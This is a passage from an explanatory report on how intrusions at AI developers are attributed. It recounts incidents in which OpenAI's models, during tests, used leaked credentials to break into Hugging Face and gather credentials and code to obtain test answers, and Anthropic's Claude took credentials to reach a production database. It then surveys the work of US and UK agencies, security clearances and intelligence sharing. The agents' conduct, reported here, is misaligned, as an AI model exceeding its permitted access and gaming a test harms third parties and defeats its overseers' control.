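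Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Of the three matches, only this one points directly to an organisation. But someone who wanted to frame OpenAI could easily have typed the hostname into a file. Even if it was genuine, an outside hacker could have taken over the server and attacked from it, as Turla did with the Iranians' servers.

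Both companies had also come across the same account on a third-party platform, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". The agents had used the account from 9 to 13 July to store data and tools. Two unrelated intruders would be unlikely to pick the same account, but it was possible, because the account belonged to somebody else and the agents had found its leaked credentials in a public archive, where others could find them too.

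The account and credential matches are not independent, because OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials in files from the staging account. If a stranger had used the leaked account to attack Hugging Face while OpenAI's agents were using it for something else, OpenAI would have found the stranger's stolen credentials there, and both the account and the credentials would have matched. But the stranger would have had no reason to leave OpenAI's hostname behind. Someone trying to frame OpenAI would have had a reason, but would also have had to choose the same account that OpenAI's agents were using that week, which OpenAI itself didn't know about. A single intrusion by OpenAI's agents explains all three matches far more easily than either alternative.

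All three matches would look the same if an outsider had broken into OpenAI, taken control of Artifactory and attacked Hugging Face from there, which would make OpenAI a second victim. The matches showed that the two companies were dealing with one incident, but not that the models were responsible. To establish the models' role, investigators needed OpenAI's records of the test runs, which include the agents' commands, messages to each other and written reasoning about how to get into Hugging Face.

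There is little doubt that OpenAI's models carried out the intrusion, and outsiders have checked some of OpenAI's account. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its main findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also treats OpenAI's agents as the source. It was written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their review could not test OpenAI's account of how it missed the earlier warnings or linked the intrusion to its models.

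### What the first accounts got wrong

The agents' base was a machine running on Modal Labs, a cloud company, and early news reports said the agents had got into Modal's systems. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quotes Modal's reply that the flaw was in a customer's code and that its own infrastructure was not compromised. Hugging Face's timeline originally described a sandbox "hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure" (quoted in Willison, 2026). On 29 July, Hugging Face amended it to clarify that a user of the provider was hosting the sandbox.

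That user was running a copy of CyberGym, which caused some confusion about the tests. According to the corrected timeline, ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's evaluation, which took place on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Anthropic also had to correct the test's name in one of its own posts. Modal and ExploitGym's maintainers were no more responsible for this intrusion than the hosting company in Rotterdam was for Tarn's, but early reports can easily make an intermediary look like a culprit or a victim.

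Hugging Face also corrected the duration. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the revised figures as about four and a half days for the whole campaign and two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems.

### Did the FBI or any other agency help?

Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies, but did not name them. Reuters, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that Hugging Face had called the FBI before hearing from OpenAI, but could not establish whether the FBI had opened an investigation. The FBI declined to comment to Reuters and Fortune. It also declined to comment when Combs (2026) asked, for *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, whether OpenAI had told federal authorities. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports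 that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) covers a later state investigation into OpenAI's conduct, not into who the intruder was.

Nothing public shows that any government agency helped identify the source. The FBI's silence is weak evidence either way, because the bureau often declines to discuss its cases. OpenAI's report is better evidence that none did. It credits outside lawyers, CrowdStrike and other experts with helping in the response, but doesn't mention an agency when it explains how the two companies made the link. An agency may still have been working on the case in parallel, but its work seems unlikely to have been decisive.

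It is also unclear what happened to Hugging Face's complaint. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* raised the question of whether Hugging Face would withdraw it after OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face chief executive Clement Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### Anthropic searches its own records

Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder, but Anthropic discovered similar incidents involving its own models only after OpenAI's announcement led it to check. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had identified six runs in which Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated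 from April. In the most serious case, Claude took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them by the time it published its findings on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything. Attribution normally starts with a victim who wants to know who broke in. In this case the source of the intrusions looked for the victims, and the two might otherwise never have learned that there was anything to investigate.

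Governments can also be the source of an intrusion. Anthropic notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The suspects in an intrusion run by AI agents should therefore probably include AI developers, the firms that test for them and government testers. Asking them to search their logs takes little effort, and an honest organisation may be able to answer within a day or two.

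### What if the source had been hostile?

Schneier thought the intrusion would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose, people would probably call it espionage, and indictments or sanctions would eventually follow. Both predictions are plausible, but the evidence would have been much weaker than it was in July.

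Hugging Face would still have had its record of the intruder's actions, the staging account and perhaps a hostname, though a careful attacker would have hidden the hostname. Even with it, Hugging Face could not have told whether the hostname had been exposed by mistake, planted as a false flag, or belonged to a machine that someone else had taken over. Nobody would have contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials or shown investigators the agents' reasoning. The company that owned the server would presumably have denied involvement whether or not it was responsible.

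Investigators could also have got the motive badly wrong. OpenAI's records are the best evidence that nobody ordered the attack and that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. From Hugging Face's side, the intrusion looked a lot like spying, because the intruder spent days collecting credentials and source code. If the models had belonged to a Chinese developer, a government working from the same traces might have identified the right organisation and still mistaken an accident for espionage.

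Even a friendly company might not disclose an intrusion. KQED says California's AI law requires developers to report only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI would have found it difficult to stay silent once it had asked about the credentials and Hugging Face had recognised the hostname. Anthropic was under much less pressure to disclose, because the organisations it reached didn't know anything had happened. OpenAI also copied the files on the staging account before removing them, whereas a company with something to hide could have deleted them without keeping copies.

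Without a cooperative source, Hugging Face would have had to trace the intrusion through the companies in between. Modal, Modal's customer and the staging platform might each have had records of who had connected and from where, but they might have refused to share those records without a court order. Even with the records, the trace could have ended at a rented server in a country that ignores such orders. An intelligence agency might then have been the only one able to trace the intrusion further.

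## Which agencies investigate an intrusion at an AI developer, and what does each do?

Most victims need a government's help to identify their attackers, because few attackers will search their own records as OpenAI did in July. In the United States, Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Obama issued in July 2016, divides that work among the FBI, CISA and the ODNI. This division still mostly holds, although some of the offices that do the work have shrunk.

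### Three jobs at once

The FBI handles threat response. It collects evidence at the victim's site, links the intrusion to related ones, finds other victims and attributes the attack. CISA handles asset response, giving the victim technical help and warning others who may be at risk. The ODNI provides intelligence support by pooling what agencies know about the threat and identifying gaps in that knowledge.

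The three jobs run at the same time and can conflict. Tarn wants to wipe the engineer's laptop and get back to work, while FBI agents would rather copy it first. Under PPD-41, the agencies have to balance the investigation against the victim's need to recover. But Tarn owns the laptop, so it decides what happens to it unless the FBI gets a warrant.

For a "significant" incident, the agencies form a joint group to run the response. According to Dark Reading's *Obama Issues Federal Government Policy For Cyberattack Response*, an incident is significant if it could harm interests such as national security, foreign relations or the economy. Obama (2016), in *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, also put a White House official in charge of a Cyber Response Group, which coordinates policy. The government formed a joint group in December 2020, after Russian intelligence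 broke into several departments through updates to SolarWinds software. A state's theft of a leading model's weights would probably also count as significant, though the contractors' misuse of an Anthropic API key probably would not.

| Job | Lead named in 2016 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | FBI and the task force it hosts, the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force | The FBI still leads |
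| Asset response | A cybersecurity centre in the Department of Homeland Security | CISA, created in 2018, took over the centre and has since lost about a third of its staff |
| Intelligence support | The ODNI's Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center | The ODNI announced in August 2025 that it would fold the centre's work into other offices |

The directive's future is less certain. PYMNTS, citing Nextgov/FCW, reported that the Trump administration planned to review it alongside a new cyber strategy. The strategy came out in March 2026, but according to Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026), it left specific directives to a later plan. A draft update of CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025) still rests on PPD-41, but it dates from the end of the Biden administration, so it is weak evidence of current policy. Horizon's mid-2026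 guide, *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, is better evidence that the agencies still divide the work this way. It describes the FBI as the lead agency for investigating intrusions and CISA as running civilian cyber defence. There is no public sign that anyone has replaced the directive.

### Where the NSA fits

The NSA does not lead any of the three jobs, and it has no power to search Tarn's network or arrest anyone. It might still help Tarn, for example by recognising the Rotterdam server from an operation it was already watching.

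Companies mostly deal with the NSA through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which was set up to work with defence contractors. The centre also houses the AI Security Center, the NSA's main office for protecting AI systems. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the NSA and several departments 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help with vetting staff, and technical support similar to what defence contractors receive.

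Most of this is more useful before an intrusion than after one. Vetting may be the most valuable part, because a developer has few ways to find out on its own whether an applicant works for a foreign intelligence service. But the partnerships are voluntary, and some companies may hesitate to reveal their weak spots to an agency that has a say over their products. Horizon notes that under an executive order of the same month, the NSA's director also decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

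### When the suspect is a spy or an employee

An AI developer could deal with both the FBI's Cyber Division and its separate Counterintelligence Division. Cyber agents handle computer intrusions, including those by foreign states. Counterintelligence agents handle espionage more broadly. For example, an engineer with authorized access to a model's weights might copy them for a foreign government without using malware or an unfamiliar server.

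Counterintelligence agents have tools that ordinary criminal investigators lack. They can demand some customer records with a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval, and can ask a secret court to authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent. They may also want to move slowly. Tarn's managers would presumably want to fire a suspected engineer immediately, while the FBI might prefer to keep him in his job for three months to see whom he meets.

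Tarn's case could easily start on one track and move to the other. The intruder used an engineer's account, and the log may look the same whether the engineer lost his password, sold it or carried out the intrusion himself, so agents would have to find out which happened.

### From the first call to somebody's name

Suppose Tarn is in San Francisco and its lawyer calls the FBI's field office there on Monday afternoon. The company could have called CISA instead, because PPD-41 requires whichever agency hears first to tell the others. The FBI doesn't have to open a full investigation, but the theft of model weights would probably interest it.

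The agents will probably first ask Tarn to stop deleting things. Rebuilding a machine destroys whatever was in its memory, and many logging systems overwrite old records after a few weeks. Tarn should copy the affected disks, save its logs and note who handled each copy. It should also stop discussing the intrusion over its own email, because the intruder may be reading it.

Records at other companies can disappear just as quickly. The FBI can send an American provider a preservation request, which requires the provider to keep existing records for 90 days while agents get the legal papers they need to see them. Agents can renew the request once, for another 90 days. Which legal papers they need depends on which records they want.

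| What investigators want | What they normally need |
|---|---|
| Copies of Tarn's disks and logs | Tarn's consent, or a warrant |
| To watch the intruder live on Tarn's network | Tarn's authorisation, which covers only the intruder's traffic |
| The name, payment details and login addresses behind an American cloud or email account | A subpoena |
| Further records, such as whom the account emailed and when | A court order based on specific facts |
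| The emails or files themselves | A search warrant, which requires probable cause |
| Records from the hosting company in Rotterdam | Help from the Dutch authorities |

Sharing evidence by consent is quick and lets a company set limits. Tarn could hand over the disk image of one laptop but refuse to provide a copy of its whole code repository. Companies often ask for a subpoena even when they are willing to cooperate, partly for legal reasons covered in a later section. Live monitoring is a harder choice because Tarn has to leave the intruder in its systems for a while, which might reveal a second foothold but might also let the intruder steal another model.

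The Dutch step is the slowest. Police forces in countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime keep contact points open around the clock and can ask one another to preserve data immediately. Getting the data usually requires a formal request between governments, which can take months. FBI agents posted at embassies can speed this up, and it is often faster still if the Dutch police open their own case. If the next server is in Russia or China, investigators most likely won't be able to trace the intrusion any further through official channels.

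The FBI compares Tarn's indicators with those in its other cases. This is probably the bureau's biggest advantage over a private investigator, who can't see what other victims told the FBI in confidence. A bank hit by the same malware, for example, may have reported it a year earlier to an office in Charlotte. The FBI generally assigns each major hacking group to one field office, so agents who have never visited Tarn may do most of the attribution. CISA can use the same indicators to warn other developers without naming Tarn.

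### When the agency calls first

The FBI may find a developer's files on a server it has seized, or an intelligence agency may learn that a foreign intelligence service has them. An FBI agent then contacts the company, often with little more than a date and an address to search for. The agent may be unable to explain how the FBI knows, since the source may be secret.

The person who answers such a call may doubt that it is genuine. In September 2015 an FBI agent called the Democratic National Committee (DNC) to warn that Russian hackers were in its network. The switchboard transferred the agent to the help desk, where a contractor made a brief search and was not convinced that the caller was from the FBI. The DNC's leaders learned of the intrusion about seven months later. The contractor's doubt was reasonable, because impersonating an investigator is a good way to get information out of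 a company. The contractor could have confirmed the agent's identity by calling back through the field office's published number.

In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found the FBI's records of victim notifications incomplete and unreliable, so the bureau could not tell whether it had warned everyone it should have. Even when the FBI warns a company promptly, the company may no longer have the logs it needs to investigate. If the intruder connected in March and Tarn keeps logs for 60 days, Tarn would learn from a call in July that something happened but would have almost no way to find out what.

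### How Britain divides the work

In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, gives advice and helps victims of serious intrusions contain the damage. It can also use GCHQ's secret sources to judge who was responsible, but it cannot arrest suspects. The police run the investigation, and ministers make the accusations.

The National Crime Agency (NCA) leads criminal investigations into the most serious attacks, and regional police units take smaller ones. The NCSC grades incidents in six categories, from a national emergency down to an attack on one person, and the grade largely determines who responds. Suspected espionage brings in MI5, the domestic security service, which relies on the police for arrests. British investigators can often get records from American providers without a slow request between governments. An agreement in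 force since October 2022 lets them send orders directly to the provider in serious cases, as long as the target isn't an American or someone in the United States.

Ministers decide whether to accuse a state publicly, and the Foreign Office usually announces the accusation. But in March 2024 the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told Parliament that hackers linked to the Chinese state had targeted the Electoral Commission and members of Parliament. The NCSC supplied the technical assessment, and the Foreign Office summoned China's ambassador.

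Companies sometimes avoid the NCSC because they fear that it will tell a regulator. In a September 2023 memorandum with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, the NCSC agreed not to pass on what a victim has told it about an incident unless the victim agrees. It may share anonymised or aggregated information, and it encourages victims to report to the ICO themselves. The ICO undertook to treat cooperation with the NCSC favourably when setting fines.

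The memorandum is not legally binding, and it doesn't remove a company's duty to report a breach of personal data to the ICO, normally within 72 hours. That duty might not apply if a thief took only Tarn's weights, although an intruder in an engineer's account has probably seen some personal data. A cyber security bill that the government introduced in November 2025 would also require regulated firms to report serious incidents to their regulator and the NCSC at the same time, so the promise of confidentiality would matter less to those firms.

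### Bodies meant for AI

All of these arrangements are older than the current AI industry. CISA made an early attempt to adapt them in January 2025 with its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, written after it ran exercises with AI companies. The playbook explains how a developer can voluntarily report an incident or a flaw and lists what to include, such as how the company noticed the problem and which AI system it affected. CISA then analyses the report, removes identifying details where necessary and shares it with others. The playbook creates no power to investigate, but it could help with attribution if two developers report the same server. That depends on companies being willing to share, and EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information was near expiry in November.

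Other industries share such reports through an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* proposed one for AI in July 2025, led by the Department of Homeland Security. No public evidence shows that the AI-ISAC has opened. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group launched in July 2026 that does part of the same job by bringing AI developers together with providers of essential services. However, the group focuses on software vulnerabilities, and sharing information about these helps companies fix them but does little to identify who exploited them.

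The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, coordinates policy and does not investigate intrusions ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, names Clayton as its head. The other members it names come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. According to Nextgov/FCW, the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

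Neither the FBI nor CISA is among the members named in that report. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who think the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA. Their concern is reasonable, because on 12 November the task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, and CISA already takes such reports. Clayton's leadership does have one advantage for attribution, because as director of national intelligence he is also responsible for the intelligence support promised under PPD-41 and could direct more of it towards AI developers.

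Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The commitment most relevant to intrusions is that companies should ensure their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Better monitoring for such behavior might have led OpenAI to its own agents weeks earlier. But the four layers do not include telling the FBI about a break-in or keeping logs for investigators.

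The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". NSPM-11 probably matters more for an intrusion at an AI developer, because it offers companies threat intelligence and practical help from government agencies.

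### Are there enough people to do the work?

CISA has lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, since Trump returned to office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). In August 2026 a group of Democratic representatives asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to examine the effects. Those who left include David Stern, who drove a programme that warned organisations about ransomware. His departure is directly relevant to cases where a victim learns of an intrusion from the government.

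CISA may face more cuts. The Record's *DHS chief signals efforts to reshape CISA* reports that Trump's 2027 budget would take more than $700 million from the agency, whose budget had been about $3 billion. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, has promised to revitalise CISA, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire about 300 people. In September about 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearance, with operational teams and regional staff taking priority (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). In October CISA began a year-long review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). Trump has since nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's security chief, to lead the agency. Nextgov/FCW notes that it had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent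 director.

A rich AI developer can partly make up for a weaker CISA by hiring a firm like CrowdStrike, as OpenAI did in July, but it can't hire anyone to issue a subpoena, so shortages at the FBI would do more harm to attribution. The public figures on those shortages are older and less specific. The administration's 2026 budget proposed cutting about $545 million from the bureau. In May 2025 its director, Kash Patel, told a House committee that the FBI needed more than that budget offered, then told senators the next day that he supported the budget.

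That October, Senator Mark Warner released figures showing that the FBI had assigned nearly a quarter of its agents to immigration enforcement, and more than 40% in the largest field offices. The bureau declined to discuss the numbers. In a more recent commentary for Nextgov/FCW, Patel pointed to the bureau's improved technology. Warner's figures do not show how many of the reassigned agents came from cyber or counterintelligence squads, so the effect on a case like Tarn's could range from slight to serious.

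## What can agencies tell a company, and who needs a security clearance to hear it?

Even a well-staffed agency that knows who broke into Tarn may not tell the company, because explaining how it knows could expose its source. In January 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant and the broadcaster Nieuwsuur reported that the AIVD, a Dutch intelligence service, had got into the network of the Russian hacking group Cozy Bear in 2014. The AIVD had also got into a security camera near the room where the hackers worked, so it could compare their faces with those of known Russian intelligence officers. This access let the Dutch warn the Americans when the group attacked the State Department, but the Russians could have quickly cut it off if they had found out about the camera.

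Leaving the source out of a warning doesn't always protect the source. Suppose only two people in the attacker's office know the address of a new server, and Tarn blocks that address the day after they rent the server. The attacker will probably suspect a leak. An agency therefore has to consider what a company will do with a fact as well as what the fact reveals.

### How agencies share part of what they know

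A tearline is the part of an intelligence report that analysts rewrite so that people with a lower clearance, or none, can read it. The name comes from paper reports, where readers could tear off the releasable text below a line.

Suppose a source in a foreign ministry reports that one of that country's intelligence services has a foothold on Tarn's build server, the machine that assembles the company's software. The report might go out in three versions.

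| Version | What it might contain | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | The name of the service, the date it got in, and what the source saw in the ministry | People with the right clearance who need to know |
| Tearline | A state group has probably had access to Tarn's build server since early May, and Tarn should look for connections to a particular address | Tarn's security team |
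| Public advisory | State hackers are attacking build servers at technology companies, with a list of addresses and file fingerprints | Anyone |

The tearline gives an engineer enough to start searching. It would be much less useful to Tarn's board, which might want to know whether Tarn has an office in the country responsible.

An advisory can name the attacker without revealing its sources. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which names six companies and many of the American models they copied. Its attribution section mostly gives conclusions without explaining how the agencies reached them. A developer can use its own logs to check some of these, such as whether a company used its model in a given month, but not the conclusion that the Chinese government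 likely knew about the copying.

That advisory is labeled TLP:CLEAR. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels for how widely recipients may share information. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol.

| Label | Whom a recipient may tell |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody else |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the same organisation who need to know |
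| TLP:AMBER | Those people, and clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels are most useful for unclassified information that an agency isn't ready to publish, such as a suspicion about who is behind an activity cluster. They are not a form of classification and have no legal force of their own. A company that ignores them mainly risks not being told anything in the future. Tarn's security chief should ask which label applies before a conversation starts, because she can't pass a TLP:RED tip to her engineers but can share a TLP:AMBER+STRICT tip with those who need it.

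An agency that wants to share the classified information itself normally does so in a secure room, where visitors leave their phones outside and usually can't take their notes with them when they go. Most people there have a standing security clearance, which is government permission for a named person to see classified information. But agencies can also admit someone without a clearance to a single briefing, after a quick check and a signed promise of secrecy.

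In April 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances after their banks' websites had been under attack for months. The executives went to more than 40 FBI field offices to join a classified video conference about who was responsible. The Justice Department publicly charged seven Iranians over the attacks almost three years later. Temporary clearances like these get information to executives quickly and can help them decide how much to spend on defence, but they don't let executives explain the decision to their staff.

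### Clearances for people and clearances for companies

An applicant for a US security clearance needs a sponsor, which can be a government agency or a company that already does classified work. The applicant fills in a long form about relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators check the answers, and officials then decide whether to grant the clearance. In 2024 and 2025 a top secret clearance took about eight months on average, and a secret one was usually faster. Someone with a clearance can read a particular report only if they need it for their work.

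Most private-sector staff get clearances through government contracts, but CISA can also sponsor people at critical infrastructure companies that have no such contract. AI is not one of the 16 sectors the government counts as critical infrastructure, but information technology is, so an AI developer could plausibly qualify. These clearances normally go only up to secret, which is a bigger limitation because reports based on intercepts or human sources are often top secret, with further restrictions on who may read them.

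A personal clearance would let Tarn's chief read a report at the FBI's field office, but not take it back to her desk. A facility clearance lets the company itself do classified work and put its employees forward for clearances. With further approval, the company can also store classified documents on its premises. To get a facility clearance, Tarn would need a sponsor with a contract that requires access to classified information. Its senior managers would also need clearances, and officials would examine its foreign owners. Foreign investment doesn't rule a company out, but it can delay the clearance. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have taken money from Gulf state funds.

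This route also makes a developer's access depend on its relations with the government. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies on military and intelligence uses of AI. Agencies can grant exceptions for listed reasons, including threat intelligence sharing. Without an exception, a developer that lost its only classified contract could also lose the basis for its facility clearance.

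The government can also withdraw personal clearances. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, and to suspend those of people at SentinelOne, the security firm where Krebs worked. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees had clearances. That is few for a large security company, and most AI developers have had less reason to seek clearances.

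In Britain, a government department or an approved contractor has to sponsor the applicant. Security Check clearance covers regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting, which includes a long interview about the applicant's private life, covers regular access to top secret material. The government's vetting service has aimed to finish most Security Checks in 25 days and most Developed Vetting cases in 95, but in January 2023 the National Audit Office found that it had been missing its targets. Companies need a separate clearance to keep material marked secret or above on their own sites.

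### What can a cleared security chief do?

Suppose Tarn's security chief has a top secret clearance. She learns in a secure room that a named intelligence service has a foothold on Tarn's build server. The engineers who would have to remove it have no clearances, and neither does the chief executive, who would have to approve shutting the server down. If she tells them what she heard, she could lose her clearance and face prosecution.

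The best time to deal with this is before she leaves the room, when she can ask for a tearline and explain exactly what her engineers need. That is probably an address, a file fingerprint or a range of dates. They don't need the name of the service. Officials may not know which details would help a company that trains AI models, so a specific request is more likely to succeed than a general request for more information.

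She should also ask what she may do, because acting on a secret can reveal it. British signals intelligence staff call permission to act on intelligence "action-on". If Tarn rebuilds only the machine the service controls the morning after the briefing, the service may work out that somebody warned the company. The agency might prefer her to rebuild all 40 build servers under cover of a planned upgrade, or to wait a week.

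If the agency can't release anything about the foothold, it may find the same fact in a less sensitive source. For example, a security firm may already have published the server's address in a report about another victim. The chief can then give her engineers that report, provided the agency agrees. She could also ask the agency to read in one senior engineer, although that engineer couldn't explain the details to the rest of the team either.

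She can order a search that she could justify without the secret. Many companies check their build servers for intruders every few months, and a new chief might reasonably do it in her first week. If the engineers find the malware, what they found in Tarn's own logs isn't secret just because an agency already knew about it. Tarn can remove the malware, show it to a security firm or share it with other developers. The chief still can't confirm an engineer's guess about which country it came from.

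A broad search without any hint of where to look could take weeks, and the security chief may struggle to justify it. A chief executive who hears only "I can't tell you why, but we need to take the build servers offline" has to trust her a great deal. A company can prepare by agreeing in advance that the security chief may order a search or shutdown up to a certain cost without giving a reason.

### Few people to brief

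Security clearances are a particular problem for AI developers because so many of their researchers come from abroad. The person who knows a training system best may not be allowed to hear why it is at risk. In the United States, only citizens can hold a full clearance, though a foreign national with rare skills the government needs can occasionally get limited access, up to the secret level. MacroPolo, a US think tank, studied leading AI researchers who published at a major conference in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those who studied in China have since become US citizens, but relatives there can still complicate an application.

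Britain is somewhat more flexible, because eligibility for Security Check clearance depends largely on how long an applicant has lived in the country. That could help developers with offices in London. However, agencies restrict some intelligence to British citizens, regardless of clearance.

The developers have responded by recruiting from intelligence agencies. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine a year earlier, and the chip company Nvidia hired 16. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent, told Reuters that too few people had relevant experience.

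In late November the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic had hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Constantin names several of the senior people in an account of that report, and Ma and OpenAI name others.

| Person | Earlier post | Role at the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Aristedes Mahairas | FBI, for nearly 24 years | Head of corporate security, OpenAI |
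| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA | Board member, OpenAI |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | Senior counsellor for national security modernisation, OpenAI |
| David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA, twice | National security advisory council, Anthropic |
| Dave Luber | Cybersecurity director of the NSA | National security advisory council, Anthropic |
| Roy Blunt | US senator | National security advisory council, Anthropic |

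None of the six is publicly known to hold a clearance now. The officials among them must have had one in government, but access ends when a person leaves. For about two years afterward, a new sponsor can normally restore the clearance without starting the process again. Nakasone retired in February 2024, so his would have lapsed by now unless an agency kept it active, as agencies sometimes do for former leaders who advise them. Blunt may never have needed one, since members of Congress have access to classified information because of their office.

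The clearest public evidence about clearances among security staff is a job advertisement. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic扩大反内鬼招聘* (2026), a Chinese business article, reports that OpenAI wanted its next senior global security investigator to hold a US government clearance. The advertisement shows that OpenAI sees a use for a clearance, but not whom it hired or what level of clearance, if any, that person holds. OpenAI and Anthropic have both supplied models for classified government work, so some of their engineers presumably have clearances, but those engineers may have little to do with the people who hunt for intruders.

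Of the six people in the table, only Mahairas runs a security department. The others advise or sit on a board, and Driscoll's job is mostly to help governments and allies adopt AI. Former officials are still useful without a clearance, because they know what an agency could release if someone asked properly. But a developer with a well-known former intelligence official on its board may still have nobody on its security team who can receive classified information outside office hours.

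Companies could also end up with more cleared staff because of their cryptography research. Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) covers a Reuters report that the NSA is considering clearances for people who do sensitive AI-powered cryptography research at companies, though Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules. The proposals would control what the companies' own researchers discover, and a researcher cleared for that purpose would not automatically be allowed to hear about an intrusion. Having more cleared staff might still make it easier to find someone to brief.

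### What followed the April 2026 promise?

In a memo on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models on an industrial scale. He promised to tell US AI companies about these campaigns, "including the tactics employed and actors involved" (quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* described this as a plan to share intelligence. The White House did not reply when ASIS International asked for details of the government's work with companies for its article *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

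NSPM-11 set an early October deadline for partnerships with developers. These may include threat intelligence, and the memorandum mentions malicious distillation. The NSA also runs a Super Intelligence Security Center that promises "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry. Public sources don't show which developers receive intelligence through these arrangements or whether any of it is classified.

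At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July, H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had fallen far behind the threat, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The White House had recently ordered the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from spies, but it had no equivalent framework for AI. An article in War on the Rocks, written after NSPM-11, argued that the government and the leading developers still lacked a two-way classified channel, and proposed a permanent centre where they would analyse threats together.

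The September advisory is the best evidence that the government kept at least part of its promise. It names actors and describes their tactics, such as spreading requests over several cloud providers and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. An AI developer could use this to look for similar accounts. But OpenAI and Anthropic had reported large campaigns by Chinese companies before the April memo, so the advisory may partly repeat what companies had told the government. It also came out five months after the promise, which is slow for blocking accounts that attackers can replace in a day. Agencies may have shared more with developers in private briefings in the meantime.

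### Do agencies take more than they give?

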